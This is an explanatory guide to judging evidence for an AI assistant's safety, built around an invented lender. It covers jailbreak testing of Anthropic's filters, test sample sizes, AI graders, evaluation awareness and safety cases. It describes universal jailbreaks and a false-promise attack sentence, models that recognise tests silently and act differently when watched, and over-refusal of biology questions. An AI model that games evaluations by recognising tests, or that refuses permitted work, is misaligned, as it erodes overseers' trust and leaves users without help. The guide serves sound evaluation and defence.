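Testers mainly looked for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the safeguards on most of the harmful questions in an area. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a preprint by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), reports the first results. Anthropic's blog post of the same name (2025) adds the results of a public demonstration. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes a second generation of the classifiers.

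| System | Who or what attacked it | Result | Refusals | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active outside testers, for an estimated 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% of traffic | High |
| Improved version, for chemical weapons only | Automated attacks | Over 95% blocked, against 14% without the filters | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 23.7% |
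| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people who passed at least one question, for about 3,700 hours | Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak | No figure | No figure |
| Second generation | Paid testers, for about 1,736 hours | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

Everyone who wrote the two papers worked on Anthropic's project, but most of the attackers were outsiders. Sharma and colleagues offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

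The first paper tested two versions of its system. People attacked a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic, a rate Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractically high, while automated attacks tested the version that was practical to use. The abstract mentions the thousands of hours of human testing close to the practical version's 0.38% increase in refusals, so a hurried reader could attribute both to the same version. The 0.38% is also uncertain, because it reflects only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic noted that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

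In the public demonstration, it took five days for anyone to pass all eight questions. Some conditions helped the attackers, since an automated grader told them when they had succeeded and Anthropic didn't repair the filters during the week. Even so, the automated test had not predicted this result.

#### The second generation

Further testing of the first generation found two kinds of weakness, so Cunningham and colleagues built a filter that reads each reply together with the question that prompted it. A check of the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter.

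The new system clearly uses less computation, 3.5% as much as the old one, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 attempts and one in the new system in 198,000. If the new system were no better, testers would find about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic's blog post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the earlier paper to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also compared both generations in the same study, where refusals fell by about 32%, from 0.073% to 0.050%. A buyer should use the second comparison.

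Cunningham and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2026, so the brochure's "peer-reviewed" claim has some basis. But submissions closed in September 2025, and the traffic test behind the 0.05% figure ran from 1 December to 1 January, so the version first sent to reviewers can't have included that result. The 95% figure comes from the earlier preprint. Both figures belong on step 2 of the ladder.

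#### What outsiders and daily use revealed

Published defences have often failed under stronger independent testing. UK Tech News' *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found some way to bypass every system it tested in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version of Anthropic's filters, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company restructured its safeguards because of weaknesses that American and British government testers found. On thezvi's reading of the August 2026 Risk Report, the AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels are.

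The most serious lapse was that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 people had this access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could spot the problem in the logs, and no laboratory test of the filters could have revealed it. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing.

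Refusal rates don't carry over to new models either. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, but professional researchers still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

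This evidence is substantial for a company worried about weapons, since it includes outside testing and candid reports of failure, but it is much less useful to the lender. It makes it plausible that a filter trained on written rules can work, and it gives the lender a reason to ask whether its vendor's filter reads the customer's question along with the reply. It doesn't include a detection rate for wrong advice about loans. The testers were also trying to break the system, whereas most of the lender's customers ask ordinary questions and would be harmed by ordinary mistakes.

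### A one-page appraisal form

The lender's staff complete one form for each method and attach the documents. The entries here are invented, except for the published figures.

| Record | The lender's entry for its output filter |
|---|---|
| Claim the research should support | The filter catches at least 90% of replies that misstate the lender's repayment policy |
| Documents, with dates | Vendor's brochure; Anthropic's preprint (2025) and conference paper (2026) |
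| Who did the work, and who gains | Anthropic's staff, testing Anthropic's filters; the vendor gains from the sale |
| Outside review, and of which figures | The 2026 paper only; not the 95%, and not the first version's reviewers for the 0.05% |
| System tested, and whether it is the one in use | Filters on Claude models; no, the vendor trained its own |
| Test material, and how it resembles the use | Attempts to get help with weapons; no resemblance to customers' questions |
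| Detection | Over 95% of automated attacks in 2025; no figure for loan advice |
| Over-refusal | 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic; unknown for the lender's |
| Cost | About 1% extra computing for Anthropic; vendor to quote for the lender |
| Later versions, outside tests and failures in use | Outsiders broke earlier versions; filters off for eleven months on one route |
| Independent replication | None for the vendor's filter |
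| Step on the ladder (1 to 5) | Vendor's filter: 1. Anthropic's detection and refusal figures: 2 |
| Fit to the use (none, partial or close) | None for the detection rate; partial for the design |
| What the committee may rely on | The approach is worth testing |
| What the lender must find out itself | Detection and over-refusal on its own customers' questions, and whether the filter runs on every route to the assistant |
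| Appraiser, date and next review | A model risk analyst who did not choose the vendor; 4 December 2026; when the vendor changes the filter, or in six months |

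## Testing the method and reporting the result

The lender has defined harmful advice and set its threshold at fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, at 95% confidence. Now it has to decide how many conversations to test, who will grade them and what to tell the auditor. Most of the arithmetic needs only a calculator, and a director who has seen it done once can check a supplier's figures the same way. The lender's figures below are invented.

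### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose the lender tests 500 conversations and finds no harmful advice. This test is too small to support the claim, because an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, which is too high to meet the claim, would produce the same result 61% of the time.

If p is the true rate of harm, each conversation has a 1 − p chance of being clean, and n independent conversations have a (1 − p)^n chance of all being clean. The lender wants that chance to be no more than 5% when p is 1 in 1,000, so it solves this equation for n:

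(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). For p = 0.001, n is 2,995 conversations. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the formula simplifies to p ≈ 3/n. After 500 clean conversations, the lender can claim only that the rate is below about 3/500, or 6 in 1,000.

If the test finds one harmful conversation, the lender has to add the chance of exactly one, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the left side of the equation, which raises the required number of conversations, n, to about 4,740.

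| Harmful conversations found | Conversations needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 4 | About 9,150 |

The lender has to choose its row before the test. If it planned for 2,995 conversations but extended the test to 4,740 after finding one failure, an assistant with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have nearly an 8% chance of passing at one of those two sizes, instead of 5%.

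Good systems will also often fail the smallest test. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, five times better than the claim requires. It would still fail the 2,995-conversation test 45% of the time. It would pass a test of 10,000 conversations that allowed up to four failures about 95% of the time. The lender settles on 4,800 conversations with at most one failure, a test this assistant would pass about 75% of the time.

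These numbers apply only to the group from which the lender draws its sample. Customers in arrears account for 50,000 of the million monthly conversations, so a random sample of 4,800 will include about 240 of theirs. Even if all 240 were clean, the lender could claim only that their rate is below 3/240, or about 12 in 1,000. The separate claim about these customers needs its own sample.

### Near-duplicate conversations

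The formula assumes the conversations are independent. Engineers who need 3,000 test conversations often write 100 scenarios and have a language model reword each one 30 ways. An assistant that handles one version of a question correctly will probably handle the other 29 correctly, so the extra versions add little evidence.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results for variants of the same scenario. A ρ of 0 means the variants are as good as separate scenarios, and a ρ of 1 means all variants of a scenario give the same result. With 30 variants and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 3,000 conversations then count as 3,000 ÷ 6.8, or about 441, independent ones. If all 3,000 are clean, the lender can claim a rate below about 0.7%, seven times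 its threshold. Adding more variants would barely help, because 100 scenarios at this correlation can never count as more than 500 independent conversations.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of shared templates on real tests by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 maths problems and scoring a language model on them. When each problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

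The correlation varies widely with the material. Qiu estimated a ρ of 0.74 for variants of a maths template but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. The lender's 3,000 conversations would count as about 134 independent conversations at the higher value and about 1,450 at the lower. Qiu studied ordinary scores rather than rare failures, so the lender can't just use either figure. It also can't calculate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. It needs either a pilot with some failures or a cautious assumption that it states openly.

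Drawing real conversations at random avoids the problem, because each draw is independent even if many customers ask the same question. For scripted tests, the report should give the number of scenarios beside the number of conversations, much as Miller recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the margin of error.

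### What a filter's accuracy hides

The vendor of the output filter offers the lender a new setting that flags 95% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each conversation has one reply, for a million replies a month, and that 1 in 500 replies is harmful.

| | Harmful replies | Harmless replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 1,900 | 9,980 | 11,880 |
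| Filter passes | 100 | 988,020 | 988,120 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter correctly classifies 1,900 harmful and 988,020 harmless replies, for an accuracy of 99.0%. A filter that flagged nothing would still be right about every harmless reply, for an accuracy of 99.8%. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for judging a filter for rare harms, so the lender should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

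Only 1,900 of the 11,880 flags, or 16%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct, and the vendor could honestly quote that figure. The share is much lower in use because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 1% of them produces 9,980 false flags.

The false alarms also take up reviewers' time. At four minutes a flag, 11,880 flags take 792 hours a month, or six people working six hours on each of 22 working days. The present setting pauses about 20,000 conversations and takes about 1,333 hours, so the new one would reduce the reviewers' workload. But reviewers who find nothing wrong with five flags out of six may start to approve flagged replies by habit. If they released one in ten of the harmful replies the filter caught, 190 would reach customers, in addition to the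 100 it missed.

### Error bars on a detection rate

The 95% detection rate is an estimate. Suppose it comes from a test in which the filter caught 190 of 200 harmful replies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%, so the result supports a claim that the filter catches at least 90%. If the filter had caught 19 of 20, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 76% to 99%, and the result would not support that claim.

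Those intervals come from the Wilson method, which many statistics packages include. Test reports more often use a simpler formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n). Miller recommends it in general, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that it usually understates the uncertainty, often dramatically, in tests of fewer than a few hundred items. For the lender's 19 out of 20, the simple formula gives an upper limit of 105%. For the lender's 50 conversations without a failure, it gives a margin of error of zero, even though 50 conversations can't prove that harm never happens.

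An interval also has to refer to the right population. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set even when the evidence doesn't show a difference on the wider population. The lender's customers will send messages other than its 200 test messages, so the lender needs the interval for the wider population.

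When the lender compares two versions, it should run both on the same replies and look at where they differ, as Miller advises. Suppose the old setting caught 180 of the 200 and the new one caught 190. If the lender treats these as two separate tests, luck could plausibly explain the difference. But if the results differed on only 14 replies, with the new setting catching 12 of them and the old one catching the other two, luck would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

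### Random samples and deliberate attacks

GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that tests the same AI systems in several ways. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red teaming (a deliberate attempt to make it fail) probes malicious use, and field testing shows how it behaves with people in realistic situations. An auditor will want to know which of these the lender has done, because none of them can replace another.

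A random sample of real conversations measures how often harm happens in ordinary use, but it seldom contains the rare trick that a determined person would look for. Suppose the lender's attackers find that the sentence "your branch has already agreed to my payment holiday" makes the assistant confirm the false promise in nine attempts out of ten. The sample does not reveal this weakness, because none of the 4,800 sampled customers wrote anything like it. Then someone posts the sentence on a debt forum, and 5,000 customers try it in a month. The assistant makes 4,500 false promises, or 4.5 per 1,000 conversations, although neither the model nor the filter has changed.

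Attacks don't measure how often the system fails for most customers, because the 90% success rate describes only one sentence. The 3/n formula doesn't work for attacks either, since the attempts aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try. If attackers fail 3,000 times, the lender can't conclude that fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 will succeed. The lender should instead report how hard the attackers tried, including their skills, hours, tools and access to the system, and whether they could see why an attempt failed.

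### Checking AI graders against people

At six minutes each, 4,800 conversations take 480 hours to read, so the lender may want another language model to grade them. Suppliers often defend such graders by citing their agreement with people. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a safety method for AI models that process audio, people and an AI grader independently labelled 500 replies and agreed on 90.8% of them. The grader missed 3 of the 186 replies that people called unsafe and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so 81% of its flags were correct. If it had the same error rates on the lender's conversations, where 1 reply in 500 is harmful, only about 1.4% of its flags would be correct.

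When harm is rare, false alarms can therefore far outnumber correct detections. Suppose the lender's grader detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, the grader flags about 11 in 1,000. If none are harmful, it flags 10 in 1,000.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such scores with a formula from medical screening. In terms of harm, it is:

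true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the lender, (1.094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) gives 0.1%, which is the true harm rate. Lee and colleagues estimate the grader's two error rates from examples that people have also labelled, and their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates. This works well when what the lender wants to count is common. For a harm this rare, the estimate of the false alarm rate has to be extremely precise. If the true rate were 0.9% and the lender used 1%, the corrected harm rate would come out at about zero. To estimate the false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations, eight times as many as the lender wanted to avoid reading.

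The lender can instead use the grader as a screen, running it on every conversation and having people read the ones it flags. False alarms then only add reading time, but the lender still has to allow for harm the grader misses. If the grader catches at least 91% of harmful conversations, the lender needs about 3,300 conversations (2,995 ÷ 0.91) without a confirmed failure. People would read about 33 of them, plus the labelled examples used to establish the 91%.

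That detection rate holds only for material like the examples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used safety graders with 6,642 human labels on replies from models under attack. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance, although earlier studies had reported high agreement with people. People labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. These were difficult cases, so the graders would probably do better on ordinary traffic. The result is still a good reason not to reuse a grader's published score for a different model or kind of test. It also casts doubt on some attack results. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and the grader has a 1% false alarm rate, the grader will count about ten as successes even if the model never gives a harmful reply.

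*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether a score is raw or corrected, how people checked the grader, what its error rates were, and which sources of random variation the interval covers. If the lender compares two assistants, it should normally check the grader on each one. A grader that scores one assistant's style more leniently can make that assistant look safer than the other when it isn't.

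### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

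A model can recognise a test without saying so, so searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested may miss this. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for two releases of Anthropic's Claude. When AISI asked the models afterwards, the newer one recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for the older. Yet without prompting, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have thought the newer model was less likely to recognise tests.

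Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet reliably show whether it recognizes a test either. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for detecting this recognition from internal activity, and none consistently beat chance. They consider this an easy case because their model relied on conspicuous cues.

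The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in their answers. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, reports that one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. However, the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model also noted that it was probably in a test but still went ahead with the hazardous task.

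*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model refuse more often. The direction of the effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability rather than safety.

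So the lender can't apply a standard correction, and a scripted test with no failures is weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. This probably matters less for testing what the assistant knows than for testing how it behaves. An assistant that doesn't know the repayment policy can't get it right just because it suspects a test, but one that tends to agree with upset customers might agree less when it thinks someone is checking.

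More realistic tests help. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated workplace that substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. AISI also built test tasks from summaries of its staff's real use. The lender could base its scripts on old customer messages, with names and account details removed. After launch, it should compare the scripted result with a random sample of live conversations. If the scripted test was clean but people found nine harmful conversations in a live sample of 3,000, the lender should rely on the live sample, because the chance of finding nine or more would be below 1% if the true rate were 1 in 1,000.

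*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that when a system behaves differently in tests and in live use, the developer has to narrow its safety claim, whatever the cause of the difference. The lender would then claim a low rate of harm "in scripted tests" and make no claim about customers until it had live results.

### Published guidance

Governments have begun to write these practices down. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and avoid generalizing beyond what the test covered. NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary.

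*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds detail for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to check AI graders against human graders on a representative sample, keep full logs of both the model and the grader, and report any sign that the model recognised the test. It also tells them to check that early results look broadly as expected, because a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance after a configuration change.

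According to the document, one of the most common and consequential errors is adjusting a system on the same data that later produces the reported result. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. The lender needs different proportions because its final test alone takes 4,800 conversations, but keeping the test data separate matters just as much. If the engineers choose the filter's setting by trying several on the 200 harmful replies, they'll probably pick one that happens to suit those 200, and the 95% will be too high.

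Neither document gives the lender a standard it can claim to have met. The network's document covers automatically graded tests of what a model can do. It leaves out red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, which together make up most of the lender's work.

### What the test report must state

An auditor should be able to recalculate the main result from the report and see what the lender left out. The table lists the minimum the report should include for this, with invented entries for the example lender.

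| The report states | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| The claim and the pass rule, and who fixed them when | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with harmful advice, at 95% confidence; at most one failure in 4,800; the head of risk fixed both two weeks before the test |
| The exact system | The model release of 1 October 2026, with the filter settings, instructions and review procedure in use; reviewers had their normal workload |
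| Where the test material came from | A random draw from one month's live conversations, one per customer, in English and Spanish |
| The number of conversations and of independent scenarios | 4,800 conversations; no reworded variants |
| The result and its uncertainty | One harmful conversation; at 95% confidence, the true rate is below 0.99 in 1,000 |
| Every failure, in full | The assistant told a customer in arrears that a missed payment would not reach their credit record |
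| Who or what graded, and how reliably | Employees from outside the assistant's team read every conversation; two of them graded the same 500 and agreed on 492; no AI grader |
| The filter's error rates and the base rate | Caught 190 of 200 harmful replies (91% to 97%); 1% false alarms; at 1 harmful reply in 500, 16% of flags are correct |
| Deliberate attacks | Two outside testers, 80 hours, with the same access as a customer; one sentence produced a false promise in nine of ten attempts; not yet fixed |
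| Signs that the model recognised a test | Does not arise for the live sample; in scripted tests, 3% of replies mentioned a test, and the true share may be higher |
| Earlier runs and departures from the plan | Two pilots of 200 conversations to improve the grading instructions, both excluded from the result; no departures |
| Who did the work and who paid | The lender's test team; the lender paid the outside testers |
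| What the result does not support | Any claim about customers in arrears, who had only 240 of the conversations and the one failure, so their rate could be as high as 2%; any later model release |
| Where the records are | Full logs, settings and software versions, which the auditor can inspect |

The sentence that worked for the attackers shouldn't appear in widely circulated copies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. The lender can likewise give the sentence to its auditor, who can try it on the assistant and record whether the report's description is fair.

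## Assembling the argument and the file

The invented lender's auditor now has an appraisal of the research behind the filter, a report on 4,800 test conversations and notes from two hired attackers. Each document may be accurate, but nobody has explained how they together show that the assistant is safe enough to keep running. That explanation belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. To write one, a team states one overall conclusion, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can settle, and explains why each piece of evidence supports its claim.

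### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

One common way to write a safety case is claims-arguments-evidence, or CAE. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define evidence as a record that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects it to a claim. One part of the lender's case could read:

- Claim: the filter flags at least 90% of harmful replies.
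- Evidence: a results file in which the filter flagged 190 of 200 harmful replies.
- Argument: the 200 replies resemble those the assistant will write in future, and the confidence interval around 95% starts at about 91%.

Without the argument, a hurried director sees that 95% is more than 90% and moves on, not knowing to ask where the 200 replies came from. Even specialists leave the argument out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a published template in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

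Goal structuring notation (GSN) presents the same reasoning as a tree diagram. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most used graphical notation. A rectangle contains a goal, GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram contains a strategy, the reasoning that gets from smaller goals to a larger one. A circle contains a solution, which is a piece of evidence. Arrows with black heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with white heads run to its context, such as the filter's settings. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished, so an auditor can find the admitted gaps by looking for diamonds.

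GSN also has symbols for reasons to doubt the argument, which specialists call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a supported counter-argument. If the filter caught only 80 of 100 harmful replies in a later sample, that would rebut the claim of 90%. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't establish the claim, although the claim may still be true. The lender would have one if its engineers had chosen the filter's setting by trying several on the same 200 replies. The authors should keep each doubt and its answer in the case so that a later reader can judge whether the answer still holds.

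### Seven kinds of evidence

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence for AI safety cases into seven families. The table puts their quality tests in plain words and adds invented examples about the lender. Lee and colleagues set no specific test for mechanistic evidence, so the test in the last row is a suggestion.

| Evidence | The lender's example | What makes it reliable |
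|---|---|---|
| Empirical: tests and user studies | The 4,800 graded conversations | The material resembles real use, covers the situations that matter, and others can repeat the test |
| Comparative: results against another system or people | Harmful advice per 1,000 conversations, assistant against call centre | Both sides faced the same kind of questions, and luck doesn't explain the difference |
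| Model-based: calculations of risk | An estimate of customers' total losses if the filter fails for a day | The assumptions are visible, real data back them, and the authors show how the answer changes with them |
| Expert-derived: structured judgement | Debt advisers rate how badly each kind of wrong answer would hurt a customer | The experts have different backgrounds, give reasons and record disagreement |
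| Formal verification: mathematical proof about software | A proof that the fee-waiver program can't waive more than $40 | The proof is sound and concerns the program actually in use |
| Operational: records from real use | Complaints, monitoring logs and filter outages | The records are recent, authentic and linked to a system version |
| Mechanistic: explanations from the model's inner workings | The developer's analysis of why the model agrees with upset customers | No specific test in the taxonomy; a sensible one is whether the explanation correctly predicts what the model does in new cases |

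The families of evidence overlap, and a claim usually needs several of them. The proof about the fee-waiver program is very strong evidence that the assistant can't waive $400, but it doesn't show whether the assistant explains the fee correctly.

Lee and colleagues found that authors often argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe. The lender would make this mistake if it compared the assistant with its call centre but had never measured the call centre's errors. Many authors also presented attack tests or audits without showing how independent, complete or recent these were. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after launch. The review covers published work up to August 2025, so companies' unpublished safety cases could be better or worse.

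### The lender's safety case

The lender will send customers in arrears straight to its staff until it has tested the assistant on enough of their conversations. Its top claim is therefore that the assistant is acceptably safe for answering written questions from customers who are not in arrears about their existing personal loans. The claim applies to the assistant with the model release of 1 October 2026 and the current filter, instructions and review procedure. The lender treats the assistant as acceptably safe if the following four sub-claims all hold.

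| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In ordinary use, fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations give harmful advice | The lender drew live conversations at random, and 2,995 clean ones are enough | 4,560 conversations with customers not in arrears, none harmful | The graders may share a misunderstanding of the policy |
| 2. People who try to obtain a false promise rarely succeed | Skilled testers with a customer's access should find the easy tricks | Notes from 80 hours of attacks | One sentence worked in nine of ten attempts |
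| 3. Customers in arrears reach an employee instead of the assistant | The account system checks payment status before a chat opens | The routing rules and 300 trial log-ins, all routed correctly | The status updates overnight, so a customer who missed a payment today still reaches the assistant |
| 4. The lender notices within an hour if the filter stops | An automatic check sends known bad replies through the filter every 30 minutes and alerts an engineer | Two months of check records, including one real outage | The check covers the website but not the phone app |

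For sub-claim 1, the lender excludes 240 conversations with customers in arrears, including the test's only failure. This is acceptable because the lender decided before the test to cover those customers in a separate claim. If it had decided this only after seeing the failure, the auditor should reject the exclusion.

The doubt about sub-claim 2 is a rebuttal that the lender can't answer yet, so the top claim fails for now. The lender can block the sentence, have the attackers try again and update the case, but it shouldn't delete the sub-claim to make the rest look complete.

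When a claim is divided into sub-claims, the risks of error also add up. If each of the four sub-claims rested on a test with a 5% chance of supporting a false claim, the chance that at least one false sub-claim had passed could be as high as 20%. An author who wants 95% confidence in the whole claim would have to test each sub-claim more strictly, at 98.75% confidence if the 5% is divided equally.

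#### A broken link

Now suppose that on 20 November the developer moved the lender to a newer model release. The test report is still accurate about the October release, but the live assistant now runs on a different one. The argument for sub-claim 1 depended on the unstated premise that the tested system and the live system are the same. By 5 December, the assistant had handled about 500,000 conversations on the untested release.

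The change is an undercutting defeater, meaning that the lender no longer has evidence that the assistant is safe, although the change doesn't show that it has become dangerous. Some evidence is affected more than the rest. The evidence about routing in sub-claim 3 still holds because the routing doesn't involve the model. The filter is unchanged, but the lender measured its 95% detection rate on the old model's replies, and the new model may word its mistakes differently. The attackers' notes are also out of date, since the sentence that worked before may now fail and other sentences may work.

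The developer may reply that the new release scores higher on its safety benchmarks. Lee and colleagues list this kind of argument, which reasons from a trusted earlier version to its successor, but note that it can't guarantee future behaviour. For the argument to apply here, the benchmarks would also have to resemble questions about loans. The lender needs to either collect a new sample of live conversations or, if the developer still offers the October release, go back to it while testing the new one.

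An auditor can find this kind of break in minutes by comparing the release named in each test report with the release named in the live system's records. Lee and colleagues list updates outside the owner's control among the main ways AI differs from aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification. The lender should include "the live model is the tested model" in the case as a separate claim, with an automatic daily check as evidence.

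### Who uses safety cases

According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Makers and operators in aerospace, the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it. The idea reached frontier AI in 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme and has published examples, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

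A safety framework, also called a frontier safety policy, sets out the tests a company will run and the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. A framework shows what a company intends to do, whereas a safety case has to show that a particular system is safe enough. Authors sometimes move too quickly from the framework to the conclusion that a system is safe. One form of argument in Lee and colleagues' taxonomy is that a system follows the company's framework and that no system following it poses an unacceptable risk. The reasoning is valid, but the second premise needs its own evidence, which is hard to obtain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, find important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real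 world, partly because models change too fast for realistic testing.

#### OpenAI's adoption in 2026

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for the safety argument to be made earlier. It now believes companies should complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new abilities add complexity.

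An article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The team responsible for a training run argues that it is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone else on the staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
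3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its contents.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI said it was still putting these practices into effect. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

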